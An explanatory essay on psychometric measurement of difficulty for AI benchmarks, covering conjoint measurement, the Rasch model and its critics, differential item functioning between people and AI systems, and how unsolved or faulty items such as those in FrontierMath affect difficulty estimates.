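The weak solver has a better chance on the medium item (38%) than the middling solver has on the hard one (27%), so moving from the hard item to the medium one helps more than moving from the weak solver to the middling one. The middling solver has a better chance on the easy item (88%) than the strong solver has on the medium one (82%), so moving from the medium item to the easy one helps more than moving from the middling solver to the strong one. Together, these comparisons imply that moving from the hard item to the easy one must help more than moving from the weak solver to the strong one. The weak solver should then have a better chance on the easy item than the strong solver has on the hard one, and it does (73% against 50%).

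Only one cell is different in the next table.

| Solver | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 73% | 38% | 12% |
| Middling | 88% | 62% | 27% |
| Strong | 95% | 82% | 78% |

The first two comparisons come out as before, but the strong solver now has a higher success rate on the hard item (78%) than the weak solver has on the easy one (73%). No set of abilities and difficulties can reproduce this table if success depends only on ability minus difficulty, whatever the shape of the response curve. The table therefore gives no consistent distances, but it still gives an order of difficulty, because the three items rank the same way for every solver and the three solvers rank the same way on every item.

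The theory also needs two conditions that guarantee a fine enough scale. Solvability requires that analysts can always find a solver or an item that makes a trade-off balance exactly. The Archimedean condition requires that enough equal steps will eventually pass any item. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that coarse data cannot test either condition separately. If a consistent ranking meets all four conditions, there are numbers for solvers and items whose differences reproduce it. Those numbers are fixed except for their zeros and a shared unit, so they form an interval scale. An analyst could still replace them with their exponentials, but the same is true of lengths in metres.

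### The Rasch model as a probabilistic version

Any table of chances from the Rasch model passes both cancellation checks, because each chance depends only on ability minus difficulty and rises with that difference. The first table above came from such a model. Brogden (1977), in *The Rasch model, the law of comparative judgment and additive conjoint measurement*, called the model a special case of additive conjoint measurement "under certain assumptions". Perline, Wright and Wainer went further and presented it as the practical form of the theory. Luce and Tukey's version does not allow for error, so a single reversed comparison contradicts it. Under the Rasch model, some reversals in the observed results are expected, and statistical tests can check the fit.

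Perline and colleagues also checked double cancellation on two sets of data. Nobody can observe one person's chance of success on an item, because the person can't take it repeatedly as if it were new, so they grouped people by total score and used each group's success rate instead. One set covered 490 released prisoners, scored on nine facts about their background that the United States parole board used to predict how they would do. The other was Rasch's own data from 1,094 Danish military recruits who took an intelligence test. On the stricter form of the check, 24% of the testable three-by-three tables failed in the parole data and 11% in the recruits' data. The loudness study they used as a baseline had found failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%.

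Sampling error alone produces some failures, and Perline and colleagues could not say how many, so neither figure refutes an interval scale. The parole data are still a problem for anyone who relies on good fit, because the overall fit statistic was 0.91, slightly better than the 1 that the model predicts, even though almost a quarter of the checks failed. A more specific test did find that six of the nine items changed in difficulty between score groups. Passing the checks is not conclusive either, because, as Perline and colleagues point out, a table can satisfy both cancellation conditions and still have no additive solution.

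### The charge that nobody tested for quantity

In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, the psychologist Joel Michell (2008) accuses psychometricians of assuming that abilities are quantities when they might only be ordered. Textbooks on item response theory list the assumptions that there is one underlying ability, that results are independent once ability is given, and that the response curve has a particular shape, but they leave out the assumption that ability is a quantity. When a model fits badly, its users question only the listed assumptions. Michell calls this pathological because the field accepts a hypothesis without seriously testing it and does not notice.

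He also doubts that good fit is much evidence. Test builders usually start with a pool of items and drop the ones that fit badly, and by dropping enough items they can make almost any model fit. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004), he describes attitude statements that he designed to have only an order. People's responses still fitted a deterministic scaling model almost perfectly. Michell infers that a probabilistic model, which allows more departures, would probably fit such data too.

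To measure length, people first observe relations among rods, such as one being longer than another, and then find numbers that mirror those relations. Measurement theorists call the observed part an empirical relational system. Andrew Kyngdon argued in 2008 that the Rasch model does not have one, because it relates probabilities and parameters, which are numbers from the start. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, reports Kyngdon's further argument that if the Rasch model and a three-parameter model both fit the same data, only the order of the solvers is the same under both.

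Kyngdon later ran a test of the kind Michell wanted, on reading results that fitted the Rasch model. According to *Measurement and Mind* (2024), the cancellation conditions held only in specific circumstances. The test gave some support to the idea that reading ability is a quantity, but Kyngdon concluded that good fit to the model alone might indicate only an order.

In a 1993 passage quoted in Linacre's *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* (1999), Norman Cliff found the evidence for interval scales unconvincing because test data contain so much error. Linacre replied that the Rasch model is the only way to turn ordinal data into an interval scale that accords with conjoint measurement, however noisy the data. This is too strong, since a model with normal curves of equal slope is also additive. The reply also lacks the evidence Cliff wanted that equal intervals exist, because it only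 offers a method that would find them if they did. In an exchange with Ward, Linacre said that the Rasch model needs only an ordered attribute. If he is right, the distances come from the model, which is roughly what its critics claim.

### What the defenders reply and concede

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, argue that item response models came from the need to handle error, not from a failure of critical thinking. Researchers test these models all the time and often reject them. Each test covers several assumptions at once, including that the measured attribute is quantitative, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh see this as normal because scientists never test a hypothesis in complete isolation.

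They also deny that measurement depends on the cancellation conditions. On their view, ability exists whether or not anyone measures it, and an item can give information about it without fitting an additive pattern. For example, intelligent people might look for a complicated answer and miss the simple one the tester wants. An item could then be relatively harder for them, which would break the pattern even if intelligence were a quantity. A failed check would therefore be a reason to doubt the set of items before doubting that the ability is a quantity.

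In this defence, Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that the common models assume a quantity in advance, that no test of fit can isolate that assumption, and that the additive relations hold between expected results, which nobody observes. They also consider it extremely unlikely that any set of items has exactly parallel curves, because the slopes would have to be equal to the last decimal place. Rasch's specific objectivity requires equal slopes, so on their account the view that the scale continues unchanged past human ability can at best be approximately true.

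Michell answered that scientists test a single hypothesis whenever they trust their other assumptions enough to blame that hypothesis for a failed prediction. He argued that psychometricians could test whether an attribute is quantitative in the same way, because the cancellation conditions separate the consequences of quantity from those of order alone. He admitted that theorists had worked out which checks are logically independent of order only for double cancellation and the next condition up, triple cancellation.

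Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008) replied to Kyngdon in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*. They agree that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint representation, but maintain that it could in principle, depending on what people will accept as an empirical relational system. They regard that as an unsettled question in philosophy. The model has something to map only if chances of success, and not just observed successes and failures, count as facts about the world.

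### The Rasch paradox

Michell's best-known argument is about where the distances in a Rasch scale come from. One way to derive the Rasch curve is to assume that a random amount, drawn from a logistic distribution, raises or lowers a solver's ability on each attempt, and that the solver succeeds if the result is at least as high as the item's difficulty. A single success then shows only that ability plus the random amount reached the item's difficulty. The distance comes from how often the random amounts change the outcome, because a solver far above an item fails less often than one just above it.

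The table compares a solver whose ability is 1 unit above an item's difficulty with one whose ability is 2 units above it, as the random element shrinks and the abilities and difficulties stay fixed.

| Size of the random element | Failures per million attempts, 1 unit above | Failures per million attempts, 2 units above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269,000 | 119,000 |
| 0.5 | 119,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 0.002 |
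| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the two solvers are easy to tell apart by their failures. By the third row, an analyst would need hundreds of millions of attempts to see the second solver fail. In the last row, every solver solves all the items up to its own level and none beyond, a pattern named after sociologist Louis Guttman. The results then give the order of solvers and items but not the distances between them. Removing all error therefore turns an interval scale into an ordinal one, even though reducing error normally improves a measurement.

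The Rasch model also fixes the size of the random element at 1, so halving the randomness doubles every distance in logits. Logits in effect measure distance relative to how erratic solvers are, so equal steps in logits are equal steps in difficulty only if solvers are equally erratic at both places on the scale.

The distances depend on the shape of the random error as well as its size. Suppose a solver succeeds on one item in 10% of attempts and on another in 0.1%. On the logistic curve, the items are 4.7 logits apart. On a normal curve, rescaled by the customary factor of 1.7 so that the two curves match in the middle, they are 3.1 apart. Both curves put the first item about 2.2 above the solver, so nearly all the difference comes from the second item, which the solver rarely gets right. Michell complains that psychometricians derive distances from an error distribution they do not know.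 This complaint is strongest for the hardest items, where rare successes are often the main evidence.

*Measurement and Mind* simulates the paradox by taking perfect Guttman data for 1,000 people and ten items and replacing growing shares of the responses with random ones. A standard fit test rejected the Rasch model when up to about 35% of the data were random. From about 65%, the model appeared to fit perfectly. This shows that passing the fit test is poor evidence of an interval scale, but it does not show that order-only data usually pass. Coin-toss responses follow a Rasch model in which every solver has the same ability and every item the same difficulty, so a good fit is expected when most of the data are random. The reliability of the ten-item test also fell as the noise grew, so a careful analyst would have seen a problem.

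Klaas Sijtsma denied in 2012 that there is a paradox. He held that the Guttman model gives a weaker scale because it does not use the information in the intervals between items. Heene objects that this information exists only if ability already has intervals, which is the point in dispute. Heene's objection is sound, but the paradox does not show that ability lacks intervals. A perfect balance that shows only which of two objects is heavier gives an order, while the error rate of a slightly unreliable balance also gives some idea of the differences in weight. Weight is a quantity in both cases. People can check those differences by another method, which they cannot yet do for ability.

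Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, replies to Sijtsma and Stephen Humphry that the paradox is genuine and that both misunderstood the significant role conjoint measurement has alongside item response models. Humphry and Sijtsma wanted better theories of what tests measure, and Michell adds that researchers can also learn something about an attribute's structure from the test items themselves. He then sketches an argument that the attributes tests assess have, at least in the first instance, a feature that is logically incompatible with quantity. This goes beyond his earlier charge that the assumption of quantity is untested, since an untested assumption may still be true. Another critic, Günter Trendler, calls conjoint measurement superfluous in psychology. Michell (2019), in *Conjoint measurement underdone*, defends it by arguing that the theory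 presumes equal magnitudes in the attribute, not a series of equal steps constructed by researchers.

### Logic, tests and the cost of having only an order

Most of those involved in this dispute accept several points of logic. An ordering that meets all of Luce and Tukey's conditions has an interval scale. A good Rasch fit does not prove that the conditions hold, and results without randomness give only an order. Items with unequal slopes break the additive pattern because each converts ability into log-odds at its own rate, so the Stanford AIMS Lab describes the two-parameter scale as interval by stipulation. The same applies to the two-parameter scale that Epoch AI uses for benchmarks.

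Researchers can test, within sampling error, whether the success rates of particular solvers on particular items satisfy the cancellation conditions, and which response curve fits those rates best. Such checks were hard in human testing because people remember items, but researchers can run an AI system on the same item many times, which makes direct tests of equal units possible. No experiment will settle whether a chance of success counts as an empirical fact of the kind Kyngdon requires.

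Without distances, the scale would still have many uses. An analyst could still rank systems by strength and use a fitted curve to predict scores, but could not justify claims about how fast systems are improving. For example, frontier scores on Epoch AI's scale rose nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as before. An analyst could compress the upper part of the scale until progress looked steady and adjust the response curves to match, without changing any predicted score.

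Items have a single order of difficulty only if their curves do not cross. Michell mentions a minority of psychometricians who follow Robert Mokken and use models that require only that the curves do not cross and that the chance of success rises with ability. Epoch AI's fitted curves for WeirdML and ARC-AGI do cross, so even the order of these two benchmarks depends on which systems take them.

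## The view that difficulty belongs to a population of solvers

On the third view, an item has a difficulty only relative to the solvers that produced the results, whether they are people, AI systems or others. A Rasch difficulty is the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of success, and on this view it should be reported with the population of solvers it applies to. Toxicologists similarly report the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals in a test, and they name the species because a dose that one species tolerates can kill another.

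This view casts doubt on the order of items as well as the distances between them. If results from AI systems place one item at 9 logits and another at 12, the second is harder for AI systems, but the results do not show which one people would find harder. Testing people can't settle the question, since they fail both. Most of the evidence about this view comes from items below the human ceiling, where analysts can compare difficulties estimated from people with those estimated from AI systems.

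### Differential item functioning

Testing organisations met the problem long ago as a question of fairness. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) quotes Scheuneman's 1979 definition, under which an item is unbiased if people with the same ability in the area have the same chance of answering correctly, whatever group they belong to. An item that doesn't meet this definition shows differential item functioning. A gap in average scores between groups is not enough to show that an item is biased, because one group may know more.

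Suppose people and AI systems take a ten-item test, and every solver has an ability of 0. Their chances of success in this invented example are as follows.

| Item | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication without a calculator | 27% | 73% |
| Picturing a folded sheet of paper | 73% | 27% |
| Each of the other eight items | 50% | 50% |
| Expected total score | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

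The multiplication has a difficulty of 1 for people and −1 for AI systems, and the reverse is true of the paper-folding item. An analyst who fits one Rasch model to equal numbers of both groups will estimate both difficulties at about 0. The model then predicts a 50% chance of success on each item, which is wrong for every solver. If three-quarters of the solvers are AI systems, the estimates are about −0.5 for the multiplication and 0.5 for the paper-folding, and the order reverses if three-quarters are people.

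In the Mantel-Haenszel test, an analyst sorts solvers into bands by total score, compares two groups' odds of success on an item within each band, and combines the comparisons. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) applied this method to a physics test and found eight items with large differences between men and women who had the same total score, two of which favoured women. On the pretest for the same sample, only one item showed a large difference. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* instead uses Lord's chi-square test, in which an analyst fits a model to each group separately, links the two scales, and compares the item's two difficulties.

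Both methods use the rest of the test to measure equal ability, so they can detect only items whose difficulty shifts relative to the others. If every item were 2 logits harder for AI systems than for people, they would flag no items and estimate the AI systems to be less able.

### Difficulties from artificial crowds

The early evidence that difficulty estimated from machines also applies to people came from researchers who wanted cheap substitutes for human test-takers. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, trained 1,000 small LSTM neural networks on each of two language tasks. They gave each network a different sample of the training data and corrupted some of the labels so that the networks would range from weak to strong. They then fitted one Rasch model to the networks' answers and another to answers from 1,000 people, and compared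 the two difficulty rankings.

| Task | LSTM crowd and people | More complex networks and people | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Noise in the human results can't explain the low correlations, because the two halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly. Lalor and colleagues did not treat the two sets of values as a common scale, because each is meaningful only for its own population, but they expected more sophisticated systems to agree better with people.

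Some of the disagreements come from differences in knowledge. A review that recommended a film with just the words "Anthony" and "Hopkins" was very easy for people to classify, presumably because they knew the actor, but hard for the networks. Other disagreements come from the answer key. One item pairs a sentence about two dogs playing in snow with one about a cat sleeping on a floor, and the official answer is that they contradict each other. It was the easiest item for the LSTM crowd and among the hardest for people, many of whom answered that both sentences could be true. The networks had trained on other labels from the same dataset and had probably learned its conventions, so the item's difficulty for people partly reflects a doubtful answer key.

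*Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2021) moved on to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It compared 183 transformers and 57 LSTM models with 27 people on seven types of reasoning item. The correlations between transformers and people varied widely. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2022) reports the same data, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

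| Type of item | Rank correlation of success rates | Linear correlation of Rasch difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical entailment (a dog is an animal) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Quantifiers (all, some) | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Propositional structure (and, or, if) | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| World knowledge | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Richer logical structure (time, numbers) | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Morphological negation | −0.28 | 0.08 |

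When every solver attempts every item, the Rasch model puts the items in the same order as their success rates, so the left column compares the order of the items and the right column also reflects the distances between their difficulties. Both columns are imprecise because people answered only 15 items of each type. With 15 items, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. On negation, people were right more than 90% of the time and the language models 55%, which left little variation among people to correlate with. The results also depended on the kind of system. The LSTM models matched human difficulties better than the transformers did on prepositional phrases (0.69), but did not match them at all on lexical entailment (−0.06).

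Later work has not found that better systems agree more closely with people about what is hard. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 language models on about a thousand multiple-choice questions from American school assessments and English-language exams. Agreement was best on reading questions for intermediate learners of English, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models were significantly more confident of the right answer when the question was harder for children. Larger models did not correlate better, even after the researchers tuned each model's confidence to match the human answers. Unlike Lalor's design, this one uses a single model's confidence in place of the success rate of a whole group.

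Mathematics shows a similar gap. *RIDE* (2025) fitted difficulties to 35 models' answers on 2,000 questions and found a rank correlation of 0.34 with the difficulty levels that people had assigned. With only Qwen models, the correlation was 0.28, so the fitted difficulties also depend on which AI systems are used. Human ratings are opinions, which may differ from how often people succeed. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found weak correlations between model-based difficulties and several kinds of human measure across six datasets.

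The size of a difficulty scale's unit, like the order of the problems, can fail to carry over from one population of solvers to another. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that simulated test-takers often differ too little from one another, so the estimated difficulties span a narrower range than human results would give.

### The same items in other languages

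Translating a test changes its circumstances while keeping the same solvers. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about a hundred language models school maths problems in 11 languages (the MGSM benchmark) and general-knowledge questions in seven (Global MMLU). Some languages are harder for the models overall, so the researchers aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the quarter of items whose rank varied least across languages as anchors. They then measured how far each of the remaining items had moved.

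Across languages, an average of 48% of the maths problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, with a mean absolute shift of 1.14 logits. The share ranged from 34% in the most stable language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu.

| Language | Items that differ from English | Mean shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.05 |
| French | 22% | 1.12 |
| German | 25% | 1.33 |
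| Chinese | 26% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.67 |
| Average | 32% | 1.50 |

The mean shifts are somewhat too large because they ignore direction, so estimation errors add to them instead of cancelling. The shares of items with significant shifts are more reliable, since the researchers set their test to keep false alarms to about 5% of the items it flagged. Translation partly preserved the order of difficulty. The rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 on both benchmarks and was positive for every pair, though it was only 0.19 for French and Telugu on the maths problems. Science and medical questions kept their order better than other subjects, yet the STEM group had the highest share of items with significant shifts, at 45%.

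This is weaker evidence about humans and AI systems than the figures suggest. The same models answered in every language, and none had more than 20 billion parameters, so the study shows how rewording affects an item's difficulty rather than how difficulty changes with a different kind of solver. It does count against treating difficulty as a property of the underlying problem, since translating a problem about apples into Telugu leaves the underlying problem unchanged.

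*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Its model gives each question the same difficulty in every language and attributes every difference to the solver, who may have one ability in English and another in Korean. A shift that affects all items equally can be described as a change in either difficulty or ability, because the results depend only on ability minus difficulty. But the model also gives each system separate abilities for questions about local culture and for culturally neutral ones. In 98% of the combinations of system and language, the system did relatively better on the cultural questions in the local language, by an average of 0.7 to 0.95 logits depending on the group of languages. A model with only one ability per language would have to treat that as a shift in the items. Part of it may come from translation, because the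 neutral questions were originally in English, while the researchers had the cultural ones translated into English. Awkward wording would therefore make the neutral questions harder in the local language and the cultural ones harder in English.

### A second component among AI systems

An item that behaves differently in two groups often draws on a second ability that the groups have in different amounts. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) concluded that most of the words it linked to such items in human tests reflected minor skills that the test designers had meant to include. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found something similar when it compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. A statistical test flagged 13 of 398 items as behaving differently when ability was measured by one overall score, but only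 one when the items were split into three kinds with a separate score for each.

Capability benchmarks show a small degree of the same effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation among systems. The largest component covers about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second gives positive weight to tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weight to video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. It is called "Claudiness" because the five systems that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest are all OpenAI's.

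The evidence for this component is weak. It was only borderline significant against random data, and the analyst had to estimate many missing scores from similar systems. But the later scores by field, with Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering and GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics, fit the pattern. Researchers also disagree on the number of components. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found three abilities in language models, with one by Ilić from the same year, which found a single general ability.

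### How several abilities change one difficulty value

Suppose success on a mathematics problem depends on a solver's mathematical skill $\theta_M$ and the problem's threshold $d$, so that the log-odds of success are $\theta_M - d$. An analyst who knows only the solver's overall ability $\theta$ can write the mathematical skill as $\theta + s$, where $s$ is the solver's surplus in mathematics. Then

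$$\theta_M - d = \theta + s - d = \theta - (d - s)$$

On the overall scale, the problem therefore has a difficulty of $d - s$. If all solvers have the same surplus, the difficulty is a single number and the Rasch model fits perfectly. In a population whose solvers all share a different surplus, the difficulty is a different number and the model fits equally well.

In the middle of the scale, many systems with different strengths contribute to a difficulty estimate, so one developer's habits have little effect on it. Few systems are near the top, and an attempt by a solver 5 logits below an item carries about a fortieth of the information of an attempt by a well-matched solver. The estimate there depends mostly on whichever systems are near the item. The table shows what an analyst would find for a problem with a threshold of 10, if every nearby system has an overall ability of 10 and specialists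 are 2 logits above or below that in mathematics.

| Systems near the problem | Average success | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two mathematics specialists | 88% | 8.0 |
| Two mathematics specialists and one coding specialist | 63% | 9.5 |
| One of each | 50% | 10.0 |
| Two coding specialists | 12% | 12.0 |

Thousands more attempts by the same two systems would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10. Only adding systems with different strengths would bring it closer, and systems from one developer may share the same strengths. An analyst can instead give each solver several abilities, as a four-ability version of Epoch AI's index with human baselines does. But each item then has a separate level of demand for each ability, so two items with different demands may have no fixed order of difficulty.

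### One number as a tool for prediction

Defenders of a single scale can accept all of this and still argue that one number predicts most of what anyone wants to know. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the systems tested on both and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median for pairs in the same subject category differed by only about 0.1 from the median for pairs in different categories. The capabilities index had a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, although the lowest was 0.46 and the index includes those benchmarks' scores. If mathematics and coding ability rise together, the surplus $s$ stays small and a difficulty value means nearly the same thing for every system.

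As with time horizons, part of this agreement comes from including systems of very different ages. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years will correlate more strongly for this reason. At the top of the scale, where systems are months apart in age, the second component accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences.

How far the reply extends beyond present systems depends on why the skills rise together. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives performance on every task, with a "contingent" one, in which developers pay for each skill separately because customers want them all. Both explanations predict similar benchmark scores, though Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent one. If that is right, a single difficulty value will keep predicting AI results as long as developers keep training systems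 on everything at once, but there is no reason to expect the same value to hold for people, who acquire their skills in other ways. Epoch AI suggests testing an unusual skill to see whether it follows general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the systems saw in training, and so can't tell which skills would be unusual for them.

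## Items that no system, or only one, has solved

All three views assume that an item has a difficulty value to interpret, but the results do not supply one when no solver has succeeded on the item. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate, just as it gave none for the law school test-takers who answered nothing correctly. Any number a published scale shows for such an item comes partly from something other than the results.

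### When every solver fails

Suppose four solvers with known abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 logits attempt an item under the Rasch model, and all four fail. A solver of ability $\theta$ fails with probability $1/(1 + e^{\theta - b})$, so the likelihood of a difficulty $b$ is the product of four such terms:

$$L(b) = \frac{1}{(1 + e^{0 - b})(1 + e^{1 - b})(1 + e^{2 - b})(1 + e^{3 - b})}$$

Every term in the denominator shrinks towards 1 as $b$ grows, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 and never reaches a peak.

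| Difficulty (logits) | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.9999999 |

A difficulty of 20 explains the failures slightly better than a difficulty of 8, and 1,000 explains them slightly better still, so the results set no upper bound. They do set a reasonable lower bound of about 1.7, because four failures would happen less than 5% of the time if the difficulty were below that.

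Further failures raise the lower bound slowly. The bound rises to about 4.6 if each solver fails 10 times and to about 7.0 if each fails 100 times. After that, each tenfold increase in attempts adds only 2.3 logits. These figures assume that attempts are independent. A system that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time for the same reason, in which case extra attempts add very little.

If the same four solvers also fail a second item, its column in the response matrix is identical to the first one's. The two items have the same likelihood at every difficulty, so the results can't rank them, even though one might be slightly too hard for these solvers and the other far too hard. Rasch's comparison of pairs doesn't help, because it uses only cases where a solver succeeded on one item and failed on the other.

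Two unsolved items attempted by different solvers have different lower bounds, but these bounds don't rank the items by difficulty either. If only the solver of ability 0 had attempted the second item, its lower bound would be about −2.9, and it could still be the harder of the two.

Test designers sometimes include unsolved tasks to leave room for progress. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 language models on formal logic in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* and added a group of much harder challenge tasks, including some that no model solves. They claim that all their tasks except the challenge group separate strong models from weak ones.

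### How the prior supplies a number

Some analysts leave out unsolved items, as the BRIDGE study did with unsolved tasks from Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Analysts can instead estimate an item's difficulty by combining the failures with a prior for that difficulty and reporting the most probable value. Different priors give very different estimates from the same four failures.

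| Prior for the item's difficulty | Estimate (logits) |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.8 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 4.0 |
| Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 3 | 4.9 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 6.2 |

Where the likelihood is flat, the failures push the difficulty estimate up only weakly, so its final value depends largely on the width of the prior.

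A flat prior has the same problem. If the prior treats all difficulties from −50 to 50 as equally probable, every value above about 8 remains almost equally probable after the four failures, and the average is about 27. Widening the range to −100 to 100 raises the average to 52. Both averages are roughly halfway between the lower bound set by the failures and the prior's arbitrary upper limit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a flat prior of this kind, but it is fitted to benchmark scores rather than single successes and failures. The beta distribution in its model cannot produce a score of exactly 0, so Epoch AI raises any score below 0.1% to 0.1%. A benchmark on which every system scored 0 would therefore enter the fit as if every system had solved one task in a thousand. This makes enormous difficulties improbable, so the fit can settle on a finite estimate. That estimate depends partly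 on the 0.1% floor, which no system actually reached, and on the prior for the benchmark's slope.

### When exactly one solver succeeds

A single success rules out very high difficulties, so the item's difficulty can be estimated. If one of the four solvers succeeds and the other three fail, the likelihood peaks at a difficulty of about 2.9, with a standard error of about 1.3. A 95% interval based on the likelihood runs from about 0.6 to 6.0, which is too wide to separate the item from most of its neighbours.

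The estimate is 2.9 whichever solver succeeded. This seems wrong at first, since a success by the weakest solver looks like evidence of an easy item. To see why it makes no difference, write out the likelihood when solver $k$ is the one that succeeds:

$$\frac{e^{\theta_k - b}}{(1 + e^{0 - b})(1 + e^{1 - b})(1 + e^{2 - b})(1 + e^{3 - b})}$$

In the Rasch model, an item's difficulty estimate depends on how many of a given set of solvers succeeded, not on which ones. If only one solver succeeded, which one it was affects only the factor $e^{\theta_k}$, where $\theta_k$ is that solver's ability. This factor multiplies the whole likelihood curve by a constant, so it doesn't move the peak.

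When exactly one of the four systems solves an item, which one it was is still evidence about whether the model is right, because the model predicts how often each system should be the only solver in such cases.

| Ability of the one successful solver | Chance, given exactly one success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 64% |

If only the weakest system solved the item, an analyst has some reason to suspect a lucky guess or an answer that leaked into that system's training data. A Rasch fit would still give a difficulty of 2.9, so the analyst has to look at the fit statistics or the solution to notice anything odd.

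In the two-parameter model, the difficulty estimate also depends on the discrimination. The estimate is about 2.6 with the discrimination fixed at 2 and about 3.9 with it fixed at 0.5, whichever of the four systems solved the item. When the analyst instead estimates the discrimination from the same four results, the difficulty estimate depends on which system solved the item.

If the strongest solver succeeded, the best fit is an infinitely steep curve, and any difficulty between 2 and 3 fits equally well. If the solver of ability 2 succeeded, the estimated discrimination is about 0.6 and the estimated difficulty about 3.6. If either of the two weakest solvers succeeded, the estimated discrimination is negative, which would mean the item gets easier as ability falls. Analysts usually prevent such results by putting a prior on the discrimination, so with one success the estimates again depend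 largely on the prior.

### Wrong answer keys and impossible tasks

An item can have no successes because it is faulty. If the answer key is wrong, the scoring program rejects correct answers, and strong solvers fail along with weak ones. If the task asks for an object that does not exist, nobody can produce it. In either case the column of the response matrix contains only zeros, exactly as it would for a sound but very hard item, and the likelihood again rises without limit. (Faulty items can also be easier to spot. If weak systems share the mistake in the key, they succeed where strong ones fail.)

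Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the model should allow for this with a feasibility parameter $\lambda$ for each item:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\lambda}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the highest chance of success that any solver can have on an item, from 1 for a sound item to 0 for an impossible one. If an item is well within the solvers' range, a run of failures is evidence of a low $\lambda$. But the parameter can't distinguish an impossible item from a sound one that is too hard for every solver. The four failures are certain at any difficulty if $\lambda$ is 0, and almost certain if $\lambda$ is 1 and the difficulty is large enough.

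Outside information about how often items are faulty can help estimate how many unsolved items are impossible. Suppose one item in ten is impossible, and the difficulties of the sound ones follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The four solvers would all fail about 13% of the sound items and every impossible one, so 47% of the items that all four fail would be impossible. If a fifth solver of ability 6 also fails, the share rises to 77%. As systems improve, they solve more of the sound items but not the faulty ones, so faulty items can come to make up most of the top of the scale.

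At least one well-known benchmark has had a much higher share of faulty items than the one in ten assumed here. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4, its hardest part. Epoch AI has since issued a corrected version, and the capabilities index uses only the corrected version's results for systems that have results on both.

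For systems tested only on the old version, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%, a correction that matters most for high scores. In Tier 4, it divides the scores by 0.6.

| Old Tier 4 score | Rescaled score | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 55% | 92% | 2.2 |

Without the correction, a system that had solved nearly every sound problem would appear to have solved about half the test, and the fit would overestimate Tier 4's difficulty. Rescaling corrects the average, assuming no system ever gets credit on a faulty problem. It doesn't identify which problems are faulty, so it wouldn't help an analyst estimate the difficulty of each one.

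### Sixty-eight open problems

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, and a large number remain open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of them into a test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, chose conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them had to be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it.

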